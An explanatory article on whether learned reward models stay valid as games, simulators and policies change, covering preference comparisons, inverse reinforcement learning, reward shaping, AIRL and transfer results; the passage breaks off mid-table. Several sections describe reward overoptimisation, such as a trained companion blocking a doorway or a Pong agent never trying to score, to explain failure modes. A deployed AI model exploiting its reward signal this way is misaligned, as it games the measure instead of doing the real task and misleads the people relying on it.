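# Reusing learned reward models as the environment keeps changing

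## What a reward model learns and what can change around it

A reward model is a learned function that scores a state, an action or a whole response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program's attempts are scored and the program is adjusted to score higher. The program being trained is called the policy, and it may be a game character, a robot controller or a language model. For some tasks, a programmer can write the scoring rule by hand, such as one point per coin. For many others, nobody knows how to write the rule, so developers train a reward model on human judgements instead.

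Those judgements come from one version of a game, simulator or product, and that version usually changes. Designers retune the physics, add levels and give characters new moves, and the policy changes as it trains. Whether the old scores are still meaningful depends on what the reward model learned and on what has changed.

In an imagined dungeon game, a player explores with a computer-controlled companion, which the studio wants people to like having along. The companion should keep the player alive, leave some of the treasure and stay out of the way in narrow corridors, but no designer can say how much each of these is worth. So for version 1.0 the studio collects judgements from playtesters, fits a reward model to those judgements and trains the companion on the model's scores.

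### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which are labels that record which of two behaviours or responses a person prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this method work for Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and marked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. A neural network adjusted its scores to agree with the answers so far, and the policy trained on those scores while people judged more clips. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

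For a language model, two responses to the same prompt take the place of the clips. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build a reward model by attaching a small output layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's final internal state into a single number.

A label only picks a winner, so something has to turn many labels into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates the scores of two items, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a person prefers A:

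P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. Suppose clip A shows the companion healing a wounded player and clip B shows it running for a chest. If the reward model scores them 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a playtester picks the healing. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

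Training uses the same formula to infer scores from people's choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the playtester chose the healing and 1.31 if they chose the chest. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all pairs.

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a raw score has no fixed zero, and a 5 from last year's reward model is not comparable with a 5 from its replacement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before comparing models. The formula also allows for disagreement, since at 73% the playtester still picks the chest about one time in four. Christiano and colleagues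 allowed for more noise by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is.

### Learning from demonstrations

The other main source of data is demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) states the problem formally. The learner is given the possible states and actions, the dynamics (the rules for how an action in one state leads to the next), and a set of the expert's recorded paths. It must find the reward function that best explains those paths. A common simplification is to make the reward a weighted sum of measurable features, which in the dungeon might be the player's health, the treasure left behind and the distance to the player. The method then looks for weights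 under which the expert's play earns the highest reward. One well-known project inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 such features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. An expert who always passes a pit by the left wall may be avoiding the pit or may prefer the left wall. Both explanations fit the recordings from version 1.0, and they predict different behaviour only when a designer moves the pit. Comparisons also have limits, but they work for tasks that people can judge but cannot perform. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

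### Why anyone keeps an old reward model

Human judgement is slower and more expensive than computation. A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to pay a person to score. In the 2017 experiments, a reward model cut the share that people had to score by a factor of roughly 1,000. About 5,000 comparisons of short Atari clips took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

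Collecting judgments of a modern language model's answers costs far more. Lambert estimates that a small contract for such data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Many newcomers use an existing reward model instead, so they score their own policy with a model trained on outputs from someone else's.

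A reward should also remain useful longer than any one policy, because it is meant to state the goal, while a policy is behavior suited to one environment. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, calling the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward carries over and probably just needs extending to any new states. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a developer may also want to train a new policy on the old reward with a stronger algorithm.

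All of that is convincing for the true goal, but a learned reward is an estimate of that goal from limited data, and the data constrain it only in the cases people happened to examine. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method does not learn a reward if its reward works only for the policy trained alongside it. In their view, such a method learns a policy and uses the reward as a training aid.

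### Five things that can change

After version 1.0 of the dungeon game ships, any of these can come between the reward model and the thing it scores:

- The dynamics. A patch makes characters heavier, and a leap that used to clear the pit now ends in it.
- The content, meaning the levels, characters, items, prompts or topics that the policy meets. The studio adds an ice cavern full of trolls, which appears in none of the clips that playtesters judged.
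- The action set, meaning the actions or tools open to the policy. The companion gains a grappling hook and can now pull the player out of danger, or into it.
- The policy. After weeks of training the companion hits on standing in a doorway and blocking it, so that the player never meets a monster and never loses health.
- The preferences. Beginners loved a companion that healed them constantly. A year later the same people are good at the game and find it smothering.

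Developers of language models face the same kinds of change. New topics change the content, a newly attached search tool enlarges the action set, and a tool that starts returning different results for the same call changes the dynamics.

### Policy shift and overoptimisation

The blocked doorway needs no patch. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it now scores. It is called policy shift when the policy causes the difference by behaving unlike the policy that produced the training data. Training is meant to change a policy's behaviour, so every successful run causes some policy shift.

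When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only of clips from the start of training in the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Lambert reports that developers of language models work from a similar assumption. They prefer comparisons of outputs from the current family of models because each model has its own patterns of writing.

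Policy shift can be harmless if the reward model scores the new behaviour sensibly. When it does not, the usual result is overoptimisation, in which training pushes the reward model's score up while real quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels. As a policy trained on a proxy, its gold score first rose and later fell. They plotted this score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. Training the proxy on more comparisons led to better gold scores and a milder decline, but they found no clean rule for how much a given amount of data reduces overoptimisation.

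*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a scaling law in which the best achievable gain in true quality, with M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and the logarithm of M. The law fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Constants aside, doubling the divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. A studio that reuses its old reward model and keeps training the companion against it increases K while M stays the same.

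*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to policy shift. It argues that when the comparisons come from the starting policy, the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

### New inputs or new answers

A troll cavern and a change of taste call for different treatment. The cavern changes the reward model's inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift, while the change of taste changes the right answer, which they call concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives examples of both. A classifier that learned to recognize cats from photographs faces covariate shift when it meets cartoons, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. Soft drink names show concept shift, because the correct word for the same drink varies across the United States.

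When only the inputs have changed, the old labels are still correct, so a developer can refit the model without new labels by giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs. This fails where nothing in the old data resembles the new inputs. For example, reweighting comparisons from version 1.0 can't help the model judge a grappling hook, because none of them contains one.

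If the right answer has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong. According to Dive into Deep Learning, there is little better to do after an abrupt change than collect new labels and train from scratch, but after a gradual change, a few more training steps on new data may be enough. Concept shift is also harder to detect. If every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same, the inputs alone would give no sign of it.

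Preference drift is concept shift in what people want, where the correct label for the same pair changes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives ordinary causes, such as people gaining experience, meeting new contexts or adapting their goals. Because people differ, labels can also drift when a game attracts a new audience, even if no individual player's preferences have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that developers often learn preferences from a single session, which cannot show whether the same person would give the same answers later. But one reversed answer is weak evidence of drift, since the playtester in the Bradley–Terry example picks the chest about a quarter of the time with no drift at all.

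The other four changes mostly alter the inputs, but the heavier characters can also change the correct score for the same input, depending on what the reward model reads. If it reads the whole clip, a leap that ends in the pit is a new input, and an obviously bad one. If it reads only the position at the edge and the button pressed, the same input that deserved a high score in version 1.0 now deserves a low one, even though no player's preferences have changed.

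### What "still valid" can mean

A developer who asks whether an old reward model is still valid may mean one of three things. The first is whether it ranks new pairs correctly, giving the higher score to whichever of two current clips people prefer. The second is whether it is still calibrated, so that people agree with about 73% of its predictions made with 73% confidence. The third is whether a new policy trained on it behaves well, which the retraining test checks by freezing the reward model, training a policy from scratch and judging that policy by an independent measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence of all three, with ranking accuracy measured on pairs held back from training.

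A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be wrong about how confident to be in that ranking. Suppose every score in the dungeon game is doubled, so that 2 and 1 become 4 and 2. Every pair keeps its order, but the stated confidence for this pair rises from 73% to 88%. If 73% was right, 88% is too high. The doubling makes no difference to a program that generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one. But a studio that sends only the doubtful pairs to playtesters would send too few.

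Good ranking does not guarantee good training either. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 95 of every 100 pairs from ordinary play but badly overrates blocked doorways. Ordinary play rarely includes blocked doorways, so the model's measured accuracy stays high even though training pushes the policy towards them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from research on overoptimisation that high accuracy on familiar data does not imply good behaviour downstream. Conversely, a reward model may misorder two bad clips and still train a good companion, provided it ranks good behaviour highest.

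## Learning a reward that survives a change in the dynamics

A reward model that captures what players want from the dungeon companion could stay in use after a physics patch. But a learned reward can fit every recording from version 1.0 perfectly and still give scores that depend on that version's physics.

### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. To narrow them down, much of the work on transfer assumes that the expert is slightly random and takes better actions more often. The odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with how much better it is. This assumption rules out the all-zero reward, which would predict an expert with no preference among actions, but it does not rule out potential-based shaping.

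To shape a reward, pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The agent gains a bonus for entering a state with high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

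[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the next term cancels against the third, and so on until only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the potential is zero once the episode has ended. The total reward of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the same.

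Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other addition to the reward does so whatever the dynamics. Programmers use shaping to speed up learning, but it makes rewards harder to infer, because demonstrations from one environment cannot distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, however many there are. Fu, Luo and Levine showed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a learned reward whose shaping is harmless under the old dynamics can produce the wrong behaviour under new ones.

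### Two doors

Suppose the companion stands in room A. The action "left" leads to room G, which is worth 10, and "right" leads to room E, which is worth 0. Entering either room ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going left from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0, so the expert goes left.

Now set Φ(A) = 9, Φ(G) = 10 and Φ(E) = 0, which is what each room is worth to someone who plays well from there. The shaped scores in room A are:

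- left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9

The score for being in G, the treasure room, falls to 10 − 10 = 0, and the preference for left now comes entirely from the scores for choosing a door. Going left still scores 9 more than going right, so this reward fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the true one.

A reward model that takes the state and the action as input would store those two numbers, 0 and −9. When a new version swaps the doors, a policy trained on the stored reward still goes left, arrives in E and earns 0 instead of the available 9. A policy trained on a state-only reward, with 10 for G and 0 for the other rooms, goes right.

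The shaping formula would still have worked after the swap. If the studio had kept Φ and recomputed the bonus from the room the companion actually reached, left would now score −9 and right 0. The problem is that each action's stored score includes the action's old outcome. Fu and colleagues give a more severe example, in which the task loops instead of ending. After they swap two actions, an agent trained on the shaped reward cycles through the bad state forever and loses a point each time.

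Comparisons leave less room for this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. If people compare clips of any length, starting anywhere, and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. Comparisons of whole episodes from the start still allow shaping, because the bonuses cancel again.

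Two gaps remain for a studio that uses short clips. In version 1.0, nobody could go left and arrive in E, so a reward that depends on the next state may give that step any score. The theorem also assumes that people judge only what happens inside the clip. A playtester who likes a clip because the companion is heading for the treasure is judging what will happen after it ends, which puts shaping back into the learned reward.

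### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to pull the reward and the shaping apart. It trains a policy to imitate the expert, alongside a discriminator, which is a classifier that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

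Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function to be learned. In each round, the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator adjusts f to tell the two sources apart, and the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This simplifies to f − log π, so the reward is f plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

Ideally, training ends when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can't tell the two apart. D is then ½ everywhere, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. An expert who values left 9 points above right would go left about 8,100 times as often as right, and the logarithms of those two probabilities are almost exactly 0 and −9. Without further restrictions, AIRL therefore learns the same reward that failed when the doors swapped.

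The remedy is to build f from two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The g part depends only on the state. The h part has the form of a potential, so it can absorb the shaping. After training, the developer discards h and trains new policies on g. Fu and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, the learned g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value of each state plus a constant.

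The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have one definite outcome, and the dynamics must link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A checkerboard shows what goes wrong without these links. If a piece must move one square up, down, left or right on every turn, it alternates between white and black. A learned reward could then add a bonus to every white square without changing the best play, since every path from a given square visits white equally often. If an update to the game allowed diagonal moves, a policy trained on that reward would stay on white. Letting the piece stand still in the original game would have linked the colours and made the bonus detectable.

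The result depends on the condition about definite outcomes. Fu and colleagues also state a theorem for dynamics that involve chance, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a counterexample. In a world of two states, both actions give the same odds of reaching each state. The states are linked and the true reward is state-only. But a state-only reward can be recovered only if the expert's actions affect which state comes next. Here they don't, so the true reward and its exact opposite explain the recordings equally well.

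The transfer experiments tested these ideas on simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall switched sides after the reward was learned. In another, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the researchers used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
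|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on a state-only AIRL reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-action AIRL reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Old policy, copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, a policy trained on the state-only reward did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The state-action reward led the new policy along the old route and into the wall. On the ant, the policy trained on the state-only reward learned a new gait, turning the body to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only about 41% as high as a policy trained on the true reward.

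A reward that must depend on actions needs another approach. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) keeps the action as an input and instead removes information about the dynamics. Its method passes the state and the action through separate encoders, which are trained so that another network cannot predict the next state from their output. Because the encodings don't reveal where a door leads, the discriminator cannot reward the choice of a door for the value of the room behind it. However, in room A the choice of door determines the next room, so an encoding that hides the next room must also hide the choice, along with any real preference players had between the doors.

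Luo and colleagues also address another weakness of adversarial rewards. By the end of training, the discriminator has been trained for so long on near-expert play that it can no longer score a beginner's play reliably, so a new policy that starts from scratch can receive misleading scores. To fix this, they build the reward from an ensemble of discriminators saved throughout training. Fu and colleagues had encountered the same problem and partly reduced it by mixing in play from the previous 20 rounds. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, Luo and colleagues report higher returns than earlier adversarial methods.

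### Why one theorem forbids transfer and others allow it

Skalse and colleagues proved a result that seems to rule out learning a reward that survives a change in the dynamics. Suppose that going left leads to G 80% of the time and to E otherwise. Let x be the learned score when going left leads to G, and y the score when it leads to E. The expert's choice depends only on the average score, so the demonstrations can at best establish that 0.8x + 0.2y = 8. Three pairs that satisfy this are x = 10, y = 0; x = 0, y = 40; and x = 20, y = −40. If a patch makes G and E equally likely, these pairs give averages of 5, 20 and −10, so the demonstrations don't determine the new average.

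The theorem generalises this to every case where a patch changes an action's outcome, however slightly. For any average score you choose, some reward fits the old environment perfectly and gives the action that score in the new one. This holds whether the demonstrations come from a perfect expert or a slightly random one.

The positive results avoid this problem by making an extra assumption. The simplest is that the reward does not depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that x and y must then be equal, which removes this freedom, although some shaping usually remains. A developer who restricts the reward in this way assumes that the true reward does not depend on the next state either, and may not be able to confirm this from the data.

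Limiting the size of the scores also helps. If the patch only moves the odds from 80/20 to 79/21, the average changes by 0.01 × (y − x). To shift it by 5 points, y would have to exceed x by 500. If all scores lie between −10 and 10, the shift can't exceed 0.2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar theorem for rewards that depend on the state and action. A reward learned from one expert carries over to any dynamics close enough to the original, with an error that grows with the difference between the original and new dynamics. This is the best theoretical support for keeping a reward after a small change to the physics.

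For large changes, the remedy is a second environment. If the studio also recorded the expert after the door swap, the recordings would show the expert going right, and no reward that scores left at 0 and right at −9 could explain them. Rolland and colleagues gave the general condition in 2022, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recount. Each environment allows its own set of shaping terms, and two environments together allow only the terms that belong to both sets. If those are just the constants, the reward is settled up to a constant, which never affects behaviour in this setting. In matrix form, with S states, the condition is

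rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2S − 1

P₀ and P₁ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, and E simply copies each state's potential to all of its actions.

This result assumes perfect knowledge of how the expert behaves, which no finite set of recordings provides. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to their two-state world and add a second environment in which one action shifts the transition probabilities very slightly. The rank condition now holds, so perfect knowledge would rule out the reversed reward. With finite data, the reversed reward still fits both experts almost perfectly, and it fails badly in a third environment where the choice of action matters.

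They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping terms. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on it in any other dynamics falls short under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Shrinking the angle from 60° to 6° weakens the guarantee about 90-fold. Their experiment used a grid with wind, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a version with rearranged controls.

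The bound's constants are too large for it to be used as a forecast. With the usual form of randomness, five actions and γ = 0.9, one factor alone is 5¹², or about 244 million. The researchers stress that this is a worst case. The bound is still useful for showing that two very different environments are better than two similar ones for learning a reward.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one large environment is usually enough to learn a state-only reward that transfers. Several studies had found that AIRL transferred poorly, and some blamed its linking condition. Zhang and colleagues instead propose the condition rank(P − I) = S − 1, where S is the number of states, P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. They treat the unknown P as random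 and let S grow. Exactly one singular value of P − I is then zero and the others cluster near 1, so the condition holds with high probability.

This argument has a gap, because the two-state world meets the rank condition and the reversed reward still fits there. P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show whether those actions made a difference. A random P of this kind also makes every state reachable from every other in a single step, while a game character can usually reach only the neighbouring squares. Zhang and colleagues allow for some obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

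Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on fresh data from the current policy, and then trained the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored data. In five transfers between mazes and between ant bodies, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC worked poorly. So when a retraining test fails, the training algorithm may be at fault, and it is worth trying another before discarding the reward.

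### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If several environments are better than one, a studio has to decide which ones to use. Changing gravity in a simulator is quick, but every demonstration takes an expert's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method for choosing the dynamics that comes with a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

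The method starts with a fixed list of possible dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In a warm-up phase, it collects demonstrations under each set of dynamics in turn until the estimated weights are roughly right. In the active phase, it calculates how much a demonstration under each set of dynamics could still reveal about the weights, based on how strongly the best policy there would respond to a small change in them. A demonstration can't reveal a change in the weights that would leave the expert's behaviour the same under those dynamics. The method picks the dynamics that would reveal the most about whatever is still uncertain, collects a demonstration, updates the weights and repeats.

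After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. A longer list lengthens the warm-up but does not change this rate. By contrast, the guarantee for cycling through the list forever gets worse as the list grows, because most requests may go to dynamics whose demonstrations add no new information about the reward. For dynamics outside the list, there is a further error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any dynamics on the list.

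Villin and colleagues tested this with simulated experts. In one experiment, they generated 100 mazes with 49 squares each and the same three goals. Choosing actively from the start, with no warm-up, has no proven guarantee, but it reached in 20 demonstrations the quality that cycling reached in 100. The two-phase method, which has the guarantee, used a third of its budget on the warm-up and caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The researchers take this as a sign that the warm-up their theory requires is too cautious.

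The active rule often picked unsolvable mazes. A slightly random expert who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. That inference relies on the model of the expert, and a human playtester in a sealed maze would more likely give up or keep testing one wall.

Another experiment used small random environments with 20 states and five actions, and tested each learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments differed from one another by uneven amounts, the worst loss (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 for active choice without a warm-up, 13.6 for the two-phase method, 19.6 for cycling and 24.4 for a reward learned in a single environment. When the ten were all about equally different, active choice and cycling had similar losses, 2.9 and 3.2, compared with 18.2 for a single environment, so most of the benefit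 came from using several environments rather than from how they were chosen.

Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment scored 20.0 and 15.1 in those two tests. Both scores beat those of the reward learned from one environment, which was free to depend on actions. This is a counterexample to the usual argument for learning a reward, which is that it transfers better than a policy.

All of this work used environments small enough to list every state and rewards that are linear in known features. The method must also compute a best policy for each set of dynamics, which would take a lot of computation in a full game. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tried it.

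### Fitting the old reward and the new policy together

Sometimes the studio can't choose its environments and has only a few demonstrations from version 1.0 and a large log of ordinary play from version 2.0, which contains no expert play and no rewards. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that inferring the reward and finding the best policy for version 2.0 at the same time removes an error that the obvious modular procedure passes on. The modular procedure infers the reward from the demonstrations, freezes it, and then works out the policy.

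Both problems involve a Bellman equation, which requires the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A fitted value function never satisfies its equation exactly, and the shortfall is called the residual. In the modular procedure, the residual left over from version 1.0 goes straight into the reward for version 2.0, where the second stage treats it as something players wanted. The coupled method searches for both value functions together. Near the solution, this has the same effect as replacing the version 2.0 residual b₂ with

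b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹b₁

where b₁ is the residual from version 1.0, P₁ and γ₁ are its dynamics and discount factor, and Π averages over actions. A small error in the version 1.0 values changes b₂ and the added term by opposite amounts, so the two cancel. Errors in estimating the dynamics of either version remain. The coupled problem is also larger, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that it wins on every dataset.

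Both methods were tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments. The target log had 25,000 episodes, and there were between 2,500 and 12,500 demonstrations. With the fewest demonstrations and the least random target policy, coupling cut the squared error in the estimated value of states from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy itself hardly improved, as its regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) fell from 0.171 to 0.168. Coupling is therefore most useful for predicting how well a policy will do, for example before deciding whether to deploy it.

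It does not solve the shaping problem. Hao and colleagues choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations by fixing an anchor, a known average reward in each state under some reference behaviour. In the sepsis test, the anchor was the option of giving no treatment. If the anchor is wrong, the method fails however much data there is. Suppose the studio decides that "right" is worth 0 in every room, including G, where the true reward is 10 whatever the companion does. The only reward that still fits the demonstrations gives 9 to going left in room A, and after the swap the policy goes left again.

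The guarantee also requires the version 1.0 data to cover the situations that the new policy will meet. Each patch requires a new log and a new joint fit, so the method does not produce a reward model that the studio can store and reuse.

### What to choose, and what a state-only reward cannot express

After a small retuning of the physics, keeping the old reward and retraining the policy is a reasonable first step. If actions may later have different outcomes, it is unsafe to use a reward that depends on actions and was learned from demonstrations in only one version of the game. A studio that cares only about outcomes should learn a state-only reward, ideally in a version where the expert's choices have clear and varied consequences. If it also cares about actions, it should collect demonstrations under at least two very different sets of dynamics, including odd ones it would never ship.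 Inverse reinforcement learning in generated levels applies the same idea by varying the levels instead of the dynamics. To check whether two learned rewards differ beyond shaping and scale, the studio can use a measure such as the STARC distance.

A state-only reward can't distinguish two ways of reaching the same state. A companion might shove the player out of a fire or shout a warning, and in both cases the player ends up on the same square with the same health. If players hate being shoved, a reward that depends only on the square and the health can't represent that. It also can't penalize effort unless the state reflects that effort. The restriction can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 892 and the state-action version 1,840.

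The studio can partly fix this by adding the relevant variables to the state. Skalse and colleagues point out that extra state variables can in principle turn any reward of this kind into a state-only one, but only if the recordings contain those variables. If the studio adds "last button pressed", the reward can again depend on the left button, and the door problem returns. Consequences such as mana spent or damage taken are safer to add because they keep their meaning when the buttons change. A shove that uses no resources and hurts nobody has no such consequence, so the studio would have to record the shove itself and ask playtesters to compare clips with and without it.

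## Handling new levels, characters and actions

A patch can leave the physics unchanged and still add levels, characters and actions that no playtester has judged, such as an ice cavern, the trolls in it and a grappling hook. The old reward model may still produce a score for all of these, but how useful that score is depends partly on whether the model learned to judge behaviour or only to recognise the levels where good behaviour happened.

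### How a reward model comes to recognise the level

Many games use procedural generation, in which an algorithm randomly creates the layout, objects and enemies for each new level. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) uses a tiny generator to explain what can go wrong when developers learn a reward from demonstrations in such games. Each level has 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which gives 60 combinations. An expert plays three of them: 3 objects and 4 enemies, 5 objects and 1 enemy, and 7 objects and 2 enemies.

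Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning then trains a discriminator to tell the expert's play from the learner's. The learner plays levels from the whole generator, so most of its recordings come from levels the expert never played. If a recording shows 1 object and 4 enemies, the discriminator can label it as the learner's from those counts, ignoring how the learner played. Only 3 of the 60 combinations of object and enemy counts appear in both sets of recordings, so counting alone would correctly label every expert recording and about 95% of the learner's.

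The reward comes from the discriminator, so it is now higher in levels that look like one of the expert's. Good and bad moves within a level receive roughly the same reward. When a move changes the counts, the effect can be perverse. In a level with 4 objects and 4 enemies, a companion could raise its score by picking up any one object, because that leaves 3 objects and 4 enemies. More demonstrations make the shortcut less reliable, but a real generator has far more than 60 combinations.

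Comparing clips from the same level avoids this shortcut, because a bonus for the level itself would raise both scores equally and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between them. Developers of language models get this protection by default because they compare two responses to the same prompt, but a studio has to pair its clips by level to get it.

### Learning the reward on a few fixed levels

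Sestini and colleagues' remedy for demonstrations, which they call DE-AIRL, has four steps:

1. Draw a small number of levels from the generator and fix them. These are the seed levels.
2. Record one expert demonstration in each seed level.
3. Learn the reward while the learner plays only the seed levels. The expert and the learner now face the same levels, so counting objects no longer separates them and the discriminator has to use their behaviour.
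4. Train a new agent on the learned reward, this time on levels from the full generator.

The method learns a state-only reward with a separate shaping term, and it includes some changes that make training steadier. The policy trains for several rounds for each discriminator update, and the discriminator also trains on play from earlier policies. Every episode runs for a fixed number of steps, because an agent that receives mostly negative scores can otherwise learn to end the episode as fast as possible. For the method's last step, the researchers use a reward saved partway through training, since the final one may be overfitted.

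They first tested this on MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent must cross two or three randomly placed rooms to reach a goal. With 40 seed levels and 40 demonstrations, the new agent came close to the expert's performance on the full generator. When the learner played the full generator from the start, neither 40 nor 100 demonstrations were enough, but 1,000 were. With 40 demonstrations, the discriminator's error quickly fell to almost zero, as one would expect if it was recognising levels.

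The other tests used DeepCrawl, a dungeon game with random maps built for reinforcement learning research. In three separate tasks, the agent had to collect red potions and leave other items, find its way through a maze, or defeat an enemy using only ranged attacks. The method needed 20 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 10 for the third. Learning on the full generator failed in all three tasks with 100 demonstrations. With 1,000, it did as well as the method on the potions and the maze, but not on ranged attacks. The experts in all these experiments were programs trained on the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method handles the inconsistencies of human players.

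Sestini and colleagues also compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the expert's behaviour and leaves no reward to reuse. The scores below are average true rewards on the full generator.

| Task | New agent trained on the learned reward | GAIL policy, same number of seed levels | GAIL policy, 100 seed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
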